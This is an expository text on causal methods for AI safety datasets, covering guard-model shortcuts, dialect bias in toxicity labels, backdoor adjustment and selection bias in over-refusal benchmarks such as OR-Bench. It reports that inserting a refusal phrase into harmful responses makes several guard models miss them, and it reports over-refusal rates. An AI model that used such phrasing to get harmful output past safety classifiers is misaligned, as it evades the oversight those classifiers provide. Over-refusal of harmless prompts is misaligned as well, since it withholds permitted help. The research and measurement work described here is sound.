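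To test whether guard models confuse the two, Feng and colleagues inserted a short refusal phrase into responses known to be harmful, leaving everything else unchanged. They tried three phrases on nine guard models from six families. As a control, they inserted three non-refusal sentences, including one irrelevant fact about geography. The table shows the results for five of the models on 282 harmful responses, with the insertion at the start. Each percentage is the share of those responses for which at least one of the three insertions changed a correct verdict of "harmful" to "unharmful".

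| Guard model | Training data | Refusal phrases | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard-7B caught only 67% of the harmful responses without the refusal phrases, so the phrases made it miss more than half of the ones it had caught. The other four models, whose developers haven't disclosed their training data, failed on 6.0% (Qwen3Guard-8B) to 18.1% (LlamaGuard3-1B). Within a model family, the smaller model was usually more vulnerable.

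The insertions show that refusal wording affects the verdicts of several guard models even when the harmful content stays the same. The experiment can't show that the training labels cause this effect. The models trained on the two audited datasets did worst, as one would expect if the labels were the cause, but the guard models also differ in size, design and underlying LLM. A cleaner test would train the same guard model twice, once on the original data and once on data that included harmful responses with refusal phrases.

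The two least affected models were trained on Aegis2, a dataset whose developers added 5,200 synthetic harmless responses, many of which explain a danger or offer other help instead of refusing outright. These examples give a guard model more ways to recognise a harmless response, so it may depend less on refusal phrases. Feng and colleagues also tried repairing the models without changing the data. In seven of the guard models, they switched off the internal components that seemed to carry the shortcut, which cut the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4% with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

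### Annotators and dialect

The evidence on dialect is older and comes from hate speech research. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, that crowdworkers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. They used the words in each tweet to estimate the probability that it was in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not exclusive to them. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller collection and with the label "abusive" at 0.35 in the larger one.

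Classifiers trained on these labels made the pattern worse for AAE speakers. Of the tweets that crowdworkers had considered inoffensive, one classifier marked 46% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English, the variety Sap and colleagues used for comparison. For the classifier trained on the larger collection, the corresponding error rates for "abusive" were 26% and 4.5%.

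More than one graph could produce these correlations. Annotators may mistake features of the dialect for rudeness, in which case the arrows run from dialect to the annotator's impression and then to the label. Or the writer's age might be a confounder that affects both dialect and swearing, with annotators reacting only to the swearing. Sap and colleagues assumed that tweets are equally toxic on average across dialects, and acknowledged that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms.

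Their experiment helps separate the explanations. They took 1,351 tweets from the two collections and asked crowdworkers whether each one could be seen as offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet, a second group was also told its likely dialect, and a third group was asked to think about the author's likely race. Each tweet received five ratings in each condition, scored 0 for "no", 0.5 for "maybe" and 1 for "yes".

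Workers gave AAE tweets an average offensiveness rating of 0.55 when they had no extra information, and 0.44 when they were either told the dialect or prompted to think about the author's race. The share of "yes" answers fell from 42.5% to 33.1% when workers knew the dialect. Swearing can't explain the difference, because the tweets were the same. The label therefore depends partly on how annotators interpret the dialect. But some workers may have given milder ratings only to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues admit, and 75% of the workers described themselves as white. Knowing the dialect made no significant difference to whether workers said a tweet offended them personally, although thinking about the author's race did.

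The experiment by Sap and colleagues supports a graph in which dialect affects the label through a mediator, the annotator's impression. The correlation between dialect and label is then causal, like the one between a weapon's name and the labels of nervous annotators, although Sap and colleagues refer to the "confounding effects" of dialect. It's still a fault in the dataset, because the label is supposed to measure offensiveness.

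The size of dialect's effect on toxicity labels may depend on the annotator. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated posts in African American English (AAE) as more toxic. The annotators' own race made no difference, which the researchers had not expected. If a project assigns tweets to annotators at random, such beliefs can make the effect of dialect larger or smaller, but they can't be a common cause of dialect and label.

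Annotators become part of a confounding path when different teams label different material. Suppose a strict team labels 40% of its prompts harmful and a lenient team labels 20%, and neither reacts to dialect. The strict team receives 400 of the 500 prompts in African American English (AAE) and 100 of the 500 in other dialects, and the lenient team receives the rest. The harmful rate is then 36% for AAE prompts and 24% for the others. This 12-point gap comes entirely from how the project assigned prompts, and it disappears when we compare prompts labelled by the same team. To make that comparison, a benchmark builder needs a record of who labelled each prompt.

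### Attempts to remove dialect bias

If annotators react to dialect, removing the correlation from a trained classifier is difficult. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried several automatic methods on the larger of the two tweet collections. One method trains a second model on dialect alone, so that the main model learns what dialect can't predict. Others discard two thirds of the training data, for example by removing tweets that are easy for simple classifiers to label, since these may contain shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues then ran each classifier on 12,000 tweets by authors who had reported their race.

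| Training data or method | White authors flagged | African American authors flagged | Gap before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 7.2% | 12.6% | 5.4 points |
| Second model that sees only dialect | 7.5% | 12.6% | 5.1 points |
| Random third of the data | 8.3% | 13.2% | 5.0 points |
| Without easy examples (AFLite) | 7.3% | 11.6% | 4.3 points |
| Hardest third (DataMaps-Hard) | 6.4% | 11.7% | 5.3 points |
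| Some AAE tweets relabelled | 6.9% | 10.6% | 3.7 points |

Training on a random third of the data narrowed the gap between authors slightly more than the method designed to handle dialect did. Keeping only the hardest third reduced the correlation between AAE and toxicity in the data from 0.41 to 0.29. A model trained on that third wrongly flagged fewer AAE tweets in the collection's own test set, but the gap between authors stayed almost the same.

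Zhou and colleagues point out that such methods had worked on tasks where the bias came from how people created the data and each example had one correct answer. Toxicity is more subjective, and the bias against AAE reflects attitudes outside the dataset. The graph suggests a related explanation: discarding tweets changes how often dialect and toxicity occur together, but each remaining tweet still has the label a biased annotator gave it.

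Relabelling addresses that problem directly, and it narrowed the gap the most. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to translate AAE tweets labelled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they relabelled the original as non-toxic, which changed 954 of 8,260 tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average. The method assumes that a tweet and its translation deserve the same label. They warn against using it in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE, and recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts as annotators instead.

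In *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to ignore the parts of a tweet whose relationship with the label changes from one group of tweets to another. The rate of false alarms on tweets in African American English (AAE) fell from 16.9% to 14.0% when they grouped the tweets by dialect, but rose to 19.6% when they grouped them by the presence of swear words and words for minorities. The technique can therefore help or hurt AAE speakers, depending on the grouping variable. Zhou and colleagues' relabelling had reached 12.7% on the same test, though with a larger model. All these rates treat the crowdworkers' labels as correct, so they may be wrong for the tweets that matter most.

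*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews this research alongside work on other languages. It argues that detectors both wrongly flag some communities and fail to protect others because they judge vocabulary instead of what a message does. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems. Most of the dialect evidence they cite dates from 2019 to 2022, before the current guard models, and concerns tweets that annotators labelled for tone. Benchmark prompts are labelled for what they request, often based on their source alone, so annotators' reactions to dialect may matter less there.

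Their own tests compare languages rather than dialects of English. They ran five open systems, including three guard models, on hateful statements and harmless look-alikes in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than individual native speakers at telling the two apart. One result closer to the dialect question is that Qwen3Guard-0.6B flagged 52% of the harmless English sentences containing a reclaimed slur, a term of abuse that its targets have adopted for themselves. However, developers built the guard models to judge requests to an LLM, so social media posts fall outside their intended task.

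Sabadin and colleagues also calculated how large a gap between groups can arise by chance. If a system's true error rate is 10% in each of ten dialects or languages, and a benchmark has 100 cases of each, the best and worst measured error rates will differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. With 800 cases of each, the expected difference is still 3.3 points.

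## The backdoor criterion and how to adjust for a confounder

Comparing prompts labelled by the same team removes a spurious gap when the team is the only common cause of dialect and label. A real benchmark may have several common causes, such as the prompts' source, topic and collection date, and holding the wrong variables fixed can create a spurious correlation. The backdoor criterion, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in the 1990s, tests whether a set of variables is suitable to hold fixed. It needs only the causal graph, so researchers can apply it before collecting any data.

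### The criterion

A backdoor path is a path between a feature and the label that begins with an arrow into the feature. (The term is unrelated to the backdoors that attackers plant in models.) Any correlation that such a path produces comes from the causes of the feature, so it isn't an effect of the feature.

A set of variables *Z* satisfies the backdoor criterion for a feature *X* and a label *Y* if it meets two conditions, given here as in Landeiro and Culotta (2016), *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*:

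1. No variable in *Z* is an effect of *X*, whether direct or indirect.
2. *Z* blocks every backdoor path between *X* and *Y*.

The first condition matters because adjusting for a variable that the feature affects can hide part of the feature's effect or open a blocked path. The second removes the correlation between the feature and the label that comes from their common causes. A set that meets both conditions is a valid adjustment set.

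Suppose a team wants to know whether phrasing affects the harm label, and draws this graph of everything else that might connect them:

```
phrasing  <--  source  -->  request  -->  harm label
```

There is one backdoor path, with the source and the request in the middle, and the team can block it by adjusting for either variable or both. A team that has lost the records of where its prompts came from could classify them by request and adjust for that instead.

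Adjusting for the request alone is no longer enough if the red-team prompts also went to a stricter group of annotators, because this adds a second backdoor path, phrasing ← source → annotators → harm label, that doesn't pass through the request. Adjusting for the source still works, and so does adjusting for both the request and the annotators.

If the graph is right, adjusting for any set that passes the backdoor criterion gives the right answer, but so does adjusting for some sets that fail it. Suppose a program sorts prompts into folders by their phrasing, with occasional random mistakes, and the annotators never see the folders. The folder is an effect of phrasing, so the set {source, folder} fails the first condition. Yet adjusting for both gives the same answer as adjusting for source alone, because the folder adds no information about the label once we know the source and the phrasing.

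This set satisfies a later rule, the adjustment criterion. That rule excludes an effect of the feature only if the effect lies on a causal path from the feature to the label or results from a later variable on such a path. The set must also block every non-causal path between the feature and the label, including those that begin with an arrow out of the feature. The criterion is complete, meaning that a set satisfies it exactly when adjustment is correct under every probability distribution that fits the graph. If the sorting program also reacted to the request, the folder would be a common effect of phrasing and request, and the set of source and folder would fail both criteria.

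### The adjustment formula

When *Z* satisfies the criterion, we can calculate the effect of setting the feature from data in which nobody set it:

```
P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)
```

For each value *z* of the confounder, we calculate the share of prompts with the label *y* among those that have both *z* and the feature value *x*. We then average these shares, weighting each by the share of all prompts in the benchmark that have the value *z*.

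The formula follows from the two conditions. Averaging over *z* after an intervention would normally require two unknown quantities, P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) and P(*z* | do(*x*)). By the first condition, setting the feature can't change *z*, so P(*z* | do(*x*)) is just P(*z*). By the second, once *z* is fixed, only the feature's own effect connects it to the label. Setting the feature is then equivalent to observing it, so P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) equals P(*y* | *x*, *z*).

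We can illustrate the formula with a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 prompts, half from a red-team set and half from a set of ordinary requests. A team wants to know whether how-to phrasing affects the harm label.

| Source | Phrasing | Prompts | Harmful label | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | How-to | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| Red team | Other | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Ordinary | How-to | 100 | 10 | 10% |
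| Ordinary | Other | 400 | 40 | 10% |

Of the 500 how-to prompts, 370 (74%) have a harmful label, compared with 130 (26%) of the other 500, a raw gap of 48 percentage points. Both percentages are averages over the sources, weighted by P(*z* | *x*), the mix of sources among prompts with that phrasing. The adjustment formula uses P(*z*) as the weights instead.

```
Raw        how-to:  0.8 × 90%  +  0.2 × 10%  =  74%
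           other:   0.2 × 90%  +  0.8 × 10%  =  26%

Adjusted   how-to:  0.5 × 90%  +  0.5 × 10%  =  50%
           other:   0.5 × 90%  +  0.5 × 10%  =  50%
```

The adjusted gap is zero. The raw gap arose entirely because 80% of the how-to prompts came from the red team, compared with 20% of the other prompts.

The earlier example of commands and questions had the same pooled figures, 74% and 26%, but its sources differed more in phrasing and less in harmfulness. We therefore can't tell how the sources differ from the size of the raw gap alone. The adjusted figure of 50% also depends on the share of prompts that comes from each source. If red-team prompts made up 90% of the benchmark and the rates within each source stayed the same, both adjusted shares would be 82%, and the gap would still be zero.

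Interpreting the zero gap as no effect also depends on the graph being right. Suppose the red-teamers preferred how-to phrasing for their most dangerous requests. The graph would then need an arrow from request to phrasing, which would create the backdoor path phrasing ← request → harm label. Holding the source fixed doesn't block this path, so the adjusted gap would no longer measure the effect of phrasing. A gap of zero could then result from a real effect and the remaining confounding cancelling out.

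### Sources with only one label or only one phrasing

We can't learn anything about real harm from adjustment when each source has a single label, as with the probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. Suppose the team labels all 500 red-team prompts harmful and all 500 ordinary ones harmless without reading them. Specialists then review the red-team set and find that a full answer would help a criminal in 300 of the 400 how-to cases but in only 10 of the other 100. How-to phrasing would be a strong sign of danger, and perhaps part of what makes the requests dangerous, yet the adjusted gap in the benchmark's labels would still be zero. That zero would not mean that a guard model should ignore how-to phrasing. The team would need to relabel the prompts one by one.

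A different problem arises when the phrasing never varies within a source. If every red-team prompt uses how-to phrasing and no ordinary prompt does, the formula asks for the share of harmful labels among ordinary how-to prompts, and there aren't any. The requirement that the data break is positivity:

```
P(x | z) > 0    for every x being compared and every z with P(z) > 0
```

Positivity requires every group to contain prompts both with and without the feature. When it fails, a regression model will still produce an estimate, but the estimate relies on the assumption that the pattern in one group extends to the other.

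Positivity can also hold with too few prompts for a reliable estimate. If 498 of the 500 red-team prompts use how-to phrasing, the estimate for red-team prompts without it depends on the remaining two. Their share of harmful labels can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and it has a weight of one half in the adjusted average. Relabelling one of the two prompts would therefore change the adjusted share for other phrasing by 25 percentage points.

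Adjusting for more variables tends to leave fewer prompts in each group. Ten yes-or-no confounders divide a benchmark into 1,024 possible groups, so 1,000 prompts can't fill them all, let alone provide both kinds of phrasing in each. A team can merge groups, but this may bring back some confounding. It can also restrict the analysis to groups that contain both kinds of phrasing, which estimates the effect only for those groups, or collect or write the missing prompts if it still has access to the source.

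### Adjusted text classifiers

Landeiro and Culotta believed they were the first to use the backdoor formula to make text classifiers more robust. In their main test, classifiers used a person's tweets to predict whether that person lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. They built a pool of 6,000 users, balanced by city and gender, and drew training sets from it in which, for example, 90% of the New Yorkers were men. They then tested the classifiers on sets with a different mix, including some that reversed the correlation.

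The method trains a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with the user's gender as an extra input. For a new user of unknown gender, it computes the prediction once as if the user were a man and once as if the user were a woman, then averages the two, weighted by the proportions of men and women in the training data. This is the adjustment formula with the words of the tweets as *x* and gender as *z*.

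Where the correlation changed most between training and testing, a strengthened version of the method was about 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression. In one setting, adjustment raised accuracy from 60% to 81%. When the correlation didn't change, the strengthened version lost at most about two points. *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2018), the journal version of this work, explains these results by the classifier's weights. Adjustment moved the weights of words typical of one gender, such as "makeup" and "bestie", close to zero, while "brooklyn" and "dodgers" kept most of their weight.

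Landeiro and Culotta don't claim that their results are causal, and they say it would be strange to claim that using a word causes somebody to have a class label. They are right when the label is a Twitter user's city. But when an annotator reads a prompt and then labels it, the words can affect the label, and the adjustment formula can estimate that effect if the graph is correct.

In one of their datasets, the confounder initially determined the label. The task was to predict from speeches whether Canadian members of parliament were Liberals or Conservatives, and the confounder was whether a member's party was in government. The Liberals governed in the earlier parliament and the Conservatives in the later one. When the training data included only five examples from the later parliament, the best approach was to discard most of the old data and keep equal numbers of each combination of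 party and status, which beat the other methods by five to fifteen points. The adjusted classifier overtook it once there were 58 new examples. A benchmark builder whose sources each have only one label faces a similar problem, and adding even a few dozen prompts whose label differs from the rest of their source may help.

Adjusting for every available variable isn't a safe default. For a simple linear model, the 2018 paper derives the error caused by leaving out a confounder:

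```
error = (effect of confounder on label) × (association of confounder with feature)
```

If either factor is near zero, there is little to correct. In a test on restaurant and business reviews, men and women wrote so similarly that the reviewer's gender was hard to tell from the text, and adjusting for gender slightly reduced accuracy. The sources in a benchmark can produce a spurious effect of phrasing only if they differ in both phrasing and harmfulness.

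Hospital records provide a closer parallel to the invented benchmark. In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023), Ding, Sheng and colleagues combined 4,405 clinical notes from two sources and trained classifiers to detect records of drug abuse. The label was positive for 41.1% of the notes from the University of Washington and 19.8% of those from MIMIC, a database of intensive-care records. This gap probably reflects how each set was sampled rather than how common drug abuse was among the patients. A classifier can exploit the gap by learning to recognize each hospital's style, a problem Ding and colleagues call "confounding by provenance".

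They trained on samples in which half of the Washington notes and a fifth of the MIMIC notes were positive, then varied these shares in the test data. When positive cases became more common in the MIMIC notes, the adjusted classifiers did better than the unadjusted ones, by up to 0.06 on a 0-to-1 measure of detection quality. When positive cases became even more concentrated in the Washington notes, the adjusted classifiers did worse by 0.01 to 0.02, probably because the hospital's style was then an even better clue than in training and adjustment kept them from using it. A guard model adjusted for source could also score lower on a test set that contains the shortcut, even if it is the better model.

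These studies used logistic regression on word lists or on the output of a small language model. The gains may differ for current guard models, which are usually fine-tuned LLMs. The studies also measured predictive accuracy, and more robust prediction is only indirect evidence that the adjustment recovered a causal effect.

### Confounders measured with error

The formula assumes that we know each prompt's value of *z*. A team that has lost its source records, or wants to adjust for topic, may have to guess *z* with a classifier. The classifier puts some prompts in the wrong group, so comparisons within each group still mix red-team and ordinary prompts.

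Even with a fairly good classifier, a lot of confounding remains. Suppose the team in the invented example guesses each prompt's source, and the guesses are wrong at the same rate in every row of the table. The true effect of how-to phrasing is still zero.

| Prompts assigned to the wrong source | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points |
| 5% | 12.9 points |
| 10% | 22.5 points |
| 20% | 35.3 points |
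| 50% (pure guessing) | 48 points |

With 20% of the guesses wrong, adjustment removes only about a quarter of the raw gap. For example, among the supposed red-team prompts, 20 of the 340 how-to prompts are really ordinary, compared with 80 of the 160 others. The how-to prompts in this group are therefore more often harmful (85% against 50%), even though phrasing has no effect.

If the error rates are known, the team can work backwards. The classifier assigns 290 of the harmful how-to prompts to the red team and 80 to the ordinary set. With *r* and *o* as the true numbers, and 20% of each misassigned:

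```
0.8r + 0.2o = 290
0.2r + 0.8o =  80      so   r = 360,  o = 10
```

These are the numbers in the original table. Repeating the calculation for the other combinations of phrasing and label restores the rest, and the adjusted gap returns to zero. In *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018) describe a similar correction for a different case, where the classifier predicts the feature whose effect is being estimated. They stress that the analyst needs to know how the predictions relate to the truth, for instance from a sample with correct values. The classifier must also be accurate enough, because at 50% error the two equations above become identical and have no unique solution. Wood-Doughty and colleagues ran into this problem with a classifier that didn't use the text, which made too many errors for them to compute the effect.

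In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017), Landeiro and Culotta tested how errors in the recorded confounder affect their method. They deliberately mislabeled some Twitter users' genders and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. When gender and city correlated much less in the test data than in training, adjusting with the correct genders raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.85, and the gain shrank as they added errors. With 20% of the genders wrong, the standard deviation of F1 across test mixes also rose from 0.028 to 0.062.

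Their remedy is to estimate the true correlation between gender and city from the gender classifier's error rate, then change some of the guessed genders until the correlation matches. With their best gender classifier, which had an F1 of 0.784, this cut the standard deviation from 0.064 to 0.021. With a poor classifier, which had an F1 of 0.557, it raised the standard deviation from 0.072 to 0.124. The method also uses the labels to revise the confounder, which does no harm in a prediction task but would need justification in a study of what affects those labels.

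When a classifier guesses a prompt's topic from its text, the phrasing may influence the guess. For example, it might label a history question "weapon-making" because it begins "How did they make". The guessed topic is then partly an effect of phrasing and fails the first condition of the backdoor criterion, even though the true topic would pass. The errors also differ between phrasings, so a single overall error rate isn't enough to correct them. A team could have people check a sample of the guesses separately for how-to prompts and for others, but recording the source when the prompts are collected is much simpler.

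### Matching similar texts

A researcher can also match each text that has the feature with a very similar one that doesn't, instead of sorting prompts into groups. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, did this for single words in film and product reviews and in two sets of comments labelled for toxicity. They removed the word from a sentence, searched the data for the most similar context without that word, and compared the two sentences' labels. "Smoothly under the direction of Spielberg" matched "it works under the direction of Kevin", and both were positive, which suggests that the director's name doesn't affect the sentiment.

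Matching has its own version of the positivity problem, because a dataset may contain no close match for a sentence. A poor match differs in more than the word, which biases the estimate. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier to separate spurious words from genuine ones, using match quality and similar information as inputs and 200 to 300 words labeled by people as training data. It ranked spurious words above genuine ones with a score of 0.66 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good enough to list words that may be spurious, but too unreliable to decide which words a guard model should ignore.

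### Refusals in chat logs

In the largest recent application of adjustment to LLM safety behaviour, *RAW* (short for "Refusal Aversion in the Wild"), Kireyev (2026) estimated whether a refusal makes people abandon a conversation. Simply comparing refused and answered conversations would mislead, because the prompt is a confounder. Models refuse risky prompts more often, and people who write risky prompts tend to send fewer further messages whatever the model does.

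The study uses the randomness in how LLMs generate text. The same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another, so among users who send identical prompts, chance largely decides who gets a refusal. For example, one request for a cartoon episode involving hypnosis appeared word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo, which refused it nine times and complied once.

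Kireyev used 354,127 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and analysed only prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool rated as having some risk. The "feature" was whether an LLM judged the model's first response to be a refusal, and the outcome was whether the user sent another message. The adjustment set was the moderation score and an embedding of the first prompt, which is a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the prompt's content.

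One set of estimates came from matching refused prompts with near-identical ones that the LLM had answered. The main estimates came from a "doubly robust" method, which uses one model to predict whether the user would continue and another to predict whether the LLM would refuse. In large samples, the estimate is right if either model is right. The effect is averaged over the conversations that the LLM refused, so the weights are P(*z* | refused) instead of the standard formula's P(*z*).

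These estimates rest on two main assumptions. The first is that, among prompts with the same embedding and risk score, refusal and the user's decision to continue have no other common cause. The second is positivity, which Kireyev calls overlap and which requires every kind of prompt to have some chance of being refused and some chance of being answered. The analysis also assumes that one conversation doesn't affect another, and it treats all refusals as the same, though some are a curt sentence and others a long explanation.

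The study covers 15 models, four of which appear in two pools of conversations, making 19 combinations of model and pool. Thirteen of these had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message, by between 2.9 percentage points (GPT-4o on a pool of risky prompts) and 17.4 points (the original GPT-4 of March 2023). The other six showed no clear effect.

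The table shows four cases where adjustment made a marked difference. Negative numbers mean that fewer users continued after a refusal. Only the first three rows are among the 13 precise cases.

| Model | Raw gap | Adjusted effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala-13b | −21 points | −3.1 points | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, risky pool | +2 points | −4.9 points | −11.5 to +1.8 |
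| GPT-3.5-turbo, risky pool | +13 points | +8.2 points | −5.9 to +22.2 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | −16 points | −24.5 points | −36.1 to −12.9 |

For Koala, most of the raw gap came from the prompts. Positivity nearly failed for Llama, which refused 68% of the risky prompts. For almost half of them, the predicted chance of a refusal was above 90%. Few similar prompts had received an answer, so the method had to extrapolate. Leaving out the prompts with extreme predictions reduced the estimate to −18.0 points. Kireyev notes that the models with the strictest safety training, whose refusals an operator would most want to study, can be the hardest to measure.

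The positive estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo probably reflects its users' persistence. Many of them resubmitted the same prompt, and 41% of the messages they sent after a refusal were empty, which made the model try again. When Kireyev matched only conversations from different users, the estimate fell to +1.9 points, with an interval that included zero. The adjustment set doesn't capture persistence because neither the embedding nor the risk score includes it.

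Researchers can't directly test the assumption that there is no other common cause. Kireyev gives the example of a jailbreak marker, a cue in a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards. The model might react to this cue even though the embedding misses it. The paper uses sensitivity analysis to report how strong such a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn each result. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) raise a similar question about systems that send each query to one of several models. They regard it as open whether the prompt and the logged context are enough for backdoor adjustment.

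RAW measures whether users stay, not whether anyone comes to harm. Users who continued after a refusal were often not satisfied. Across the 13 precise cases, 58% of their non-empty messages repeated or rephrased the refused request, and another 20% used jailbreak tactics. A refusal that drives a user away may have been a mistake or may have stopped something dangerous, and the estimates don't show which.

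The method's main advantage is that an LLM's random sampling supplies both refused and answered copies of the same prompt. The method would also lose this advantage if applied to the phrasing of benchmark prompts, because no comparable process supplies how-to and other versions of the same request. The writer chose the phrasing, possibly for reasons that also affect the label, so the estimate would depend much more on having the right graph.

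## Variables that should not be adjusted for

A team that adjusts for every variable it has recorded, hoping to remove confounding, can create a false effect if one of them is a collider or hide a real effect if one is a mediator. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) blame textbooks for encouraging this habit, since most explain the risk of leaving out relevant variables but contain little on which variables are harmful to adjust for. The way a team selects prompts can also introduce collider bias, even if the team adjusts for nothing.

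### Choosing which prompts to keep

A team can create a correlation by how it selects prompts, as in the earlier example of alarming words. Suppose that half the prompts in a pool of 1,000 have how-to phrasing, half are harmful, and the two traits are independent. If the team discards the 250 prompts with neither trait, 50% of the remaining prompts with how-to phrasing are harmful, compared with 100% of those without it. Whether a prompt is kept depends on both traits, which makes it a collider. The benchmark contains only kept prompts, so any analysis of it holds this collider fixed. Adjusting for source or topic doesn't remove the correlation, because the open path doesn't run through them.

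Real filters are usually less strict. Suppose the team keeps the prompts that some model refuses, and the model refuses 90% of the harmful how-to prompts, 80% of the other harmful prompts, 40% of the harmless how-to prompts and 4% of the other harmless prompts. The team then keeps 225, 200, 100 and 10 prompts from the four groups. About 69% of the how-to prompts it keeps are harmful, compared with 95% of the other prompts it keeps.

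The distortion is easiest to calculate with an odds ratio, which is the odds of harm with the feature divided by the odds without it. A ratio of 1 means no association.

```
odds ratio      odds ratio      s(feature, harmful) × s(no feature, harmless)
among kept   =  in the pool  ×  ---------------------------------------------
prompts                         s(feature, harmless) × s(no feature, harmful)
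```

The term *s* is the chance that the team keeps a prompt of that kind. In the example, the fraction is (0.9 × 0.04) / (0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.11, so the kept prompts show a strong association that was absent from the pool. If the team knows these chances, it can restore the original balance by weighting each kept prompt by 1/*s*. Weighting can't correct for the first filter, because that filter removed every harmless prompt without the phrasing.

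A filter that depends only on the label does less damage, because the fraction is then 1. Suppose 20% of 500 how-to prompts and 10% of 500 other prompts are harmful, and the team keeps every harmful prompt but only one in five harmless ones. The harmful shares rise to 56% and 36%, so the gap doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points, while the odds ratio stays at 2.25. Cinelli and colleagues note that this kind of selection still allows a valid test of whether an effect is zero, though it gives the wrong size for an effect that isn't.

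### Prompts that models refused

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a large test of over-refusal. An LLM wrote openly harmful requests and rewrote each one into five milder prompts. Three other LLMs then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. If they flagged a prompt, a model without safety moderation answered it, and the prompt was kept if the three LLMs judged the answer safe. The full set contains 80,000 supposedly harmless prompts, selected without regard to whether models refused them.

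Cui and colleagues built a smaller subset, OR-Bench-Hard-1K, by sampling about 1,000 prompts that at least three large models had refused. They name six models used in this selection. The table gives refusal rates for five of these models and for two others.

| Model | Named as a selecting model | Refused, full set | Refused, Hard-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b | Yes | 13.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | 9.0% | 91.0% |
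| Qwen1.5-72B | Yes | 5.1% | 46.9% |
| Llama-3-70b | Yes | 2.2% | 37.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | Yes | 0.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 | No | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Mistral Medium | No | 2.6% | 13.9% |

If the six named models made up the whole panel, their average refusal rate on Hard-1K had to be at least 50%, however often they refuse prompts in ordinary use. The actual average was 62%. The selection also changed how models compare. GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 refused almost four times as many prompts as Claude 3 Opus on the full set, but far fewer on Hard-1K. Llama-2-70b refused the least of the three Llama-2 models on the full set and the most on Hard-1K. Cui and colleagues suspect this reversal results from how they built the subset. They call the Hard-1K results "amplified" and recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use. They also used keywords to detect refusals on one set and GPT-4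 on the other, but the two methods differed by at most 5.5 points in a check of six models.

The paper's main finding holds up better. Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 when the harmless prompts came from Hard-1K. The correlation is 0.88 when recalculated from the published figures for the 20 models tested on the full set, so the way Hard-1K was selected didn't create the trade-off.

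Every prompt in Hard-1K counts as harmless, so wording can't correlate with the harm label within that set. However, the benchmark pairs it with 600 harmful prompts that the moderating LLMs had flagged, whether or not any model refused them. Selecting for refusal should therefore make wording that triggers refusals more common among the harmless prompts but not among the harmful ones. A guard model trained on both sets could learn to treat such wording as weaker evidence of harm than it is, or even as evidence of harmlessness.

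Benchmark builders can check whether using a model as a filter raised or lowered its final score. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compares five families of filtering models with models that took no part in the filtering. It argues that a systematic bias would have raised the scores of all five families, but only Claude and GPT stood out, and both already had a reputation for strong safety training. That explanation is plausible, but a comparison between families can't separate a family's real safety from an advantage from filtering. The paper also compares filtering models with others in the same family, which is more informative because their training is likely to be more similar.

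### Prompts that models got wrong

Teams also keep examples because models fail on them. This makes a test harder and can reduce the work of checking it. *Keeping Up with the Language Models* (2023), a benchmark for social bias, kept examples that language models had misclassified, partly to limit how much offensive text its human validators had to read.

A model's mistake depends on both the label and the features that the model relies on, so it is another collider. For example, a guard model might flag only prompts with alarming words, and flag all of them. In a pool of 1,000 prompts where half contain alarming words, half are harmful, and the two are independent, it wrongly flags 250 harmless prompts and misses 250 harmful ones. If the team keeps only those 500 mistakes, every prompt with an alarming word is harmless and all the others are harmful. The original shortcut then scores zero,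 but a model can score 100% by flagging only the prompts without alarming words.

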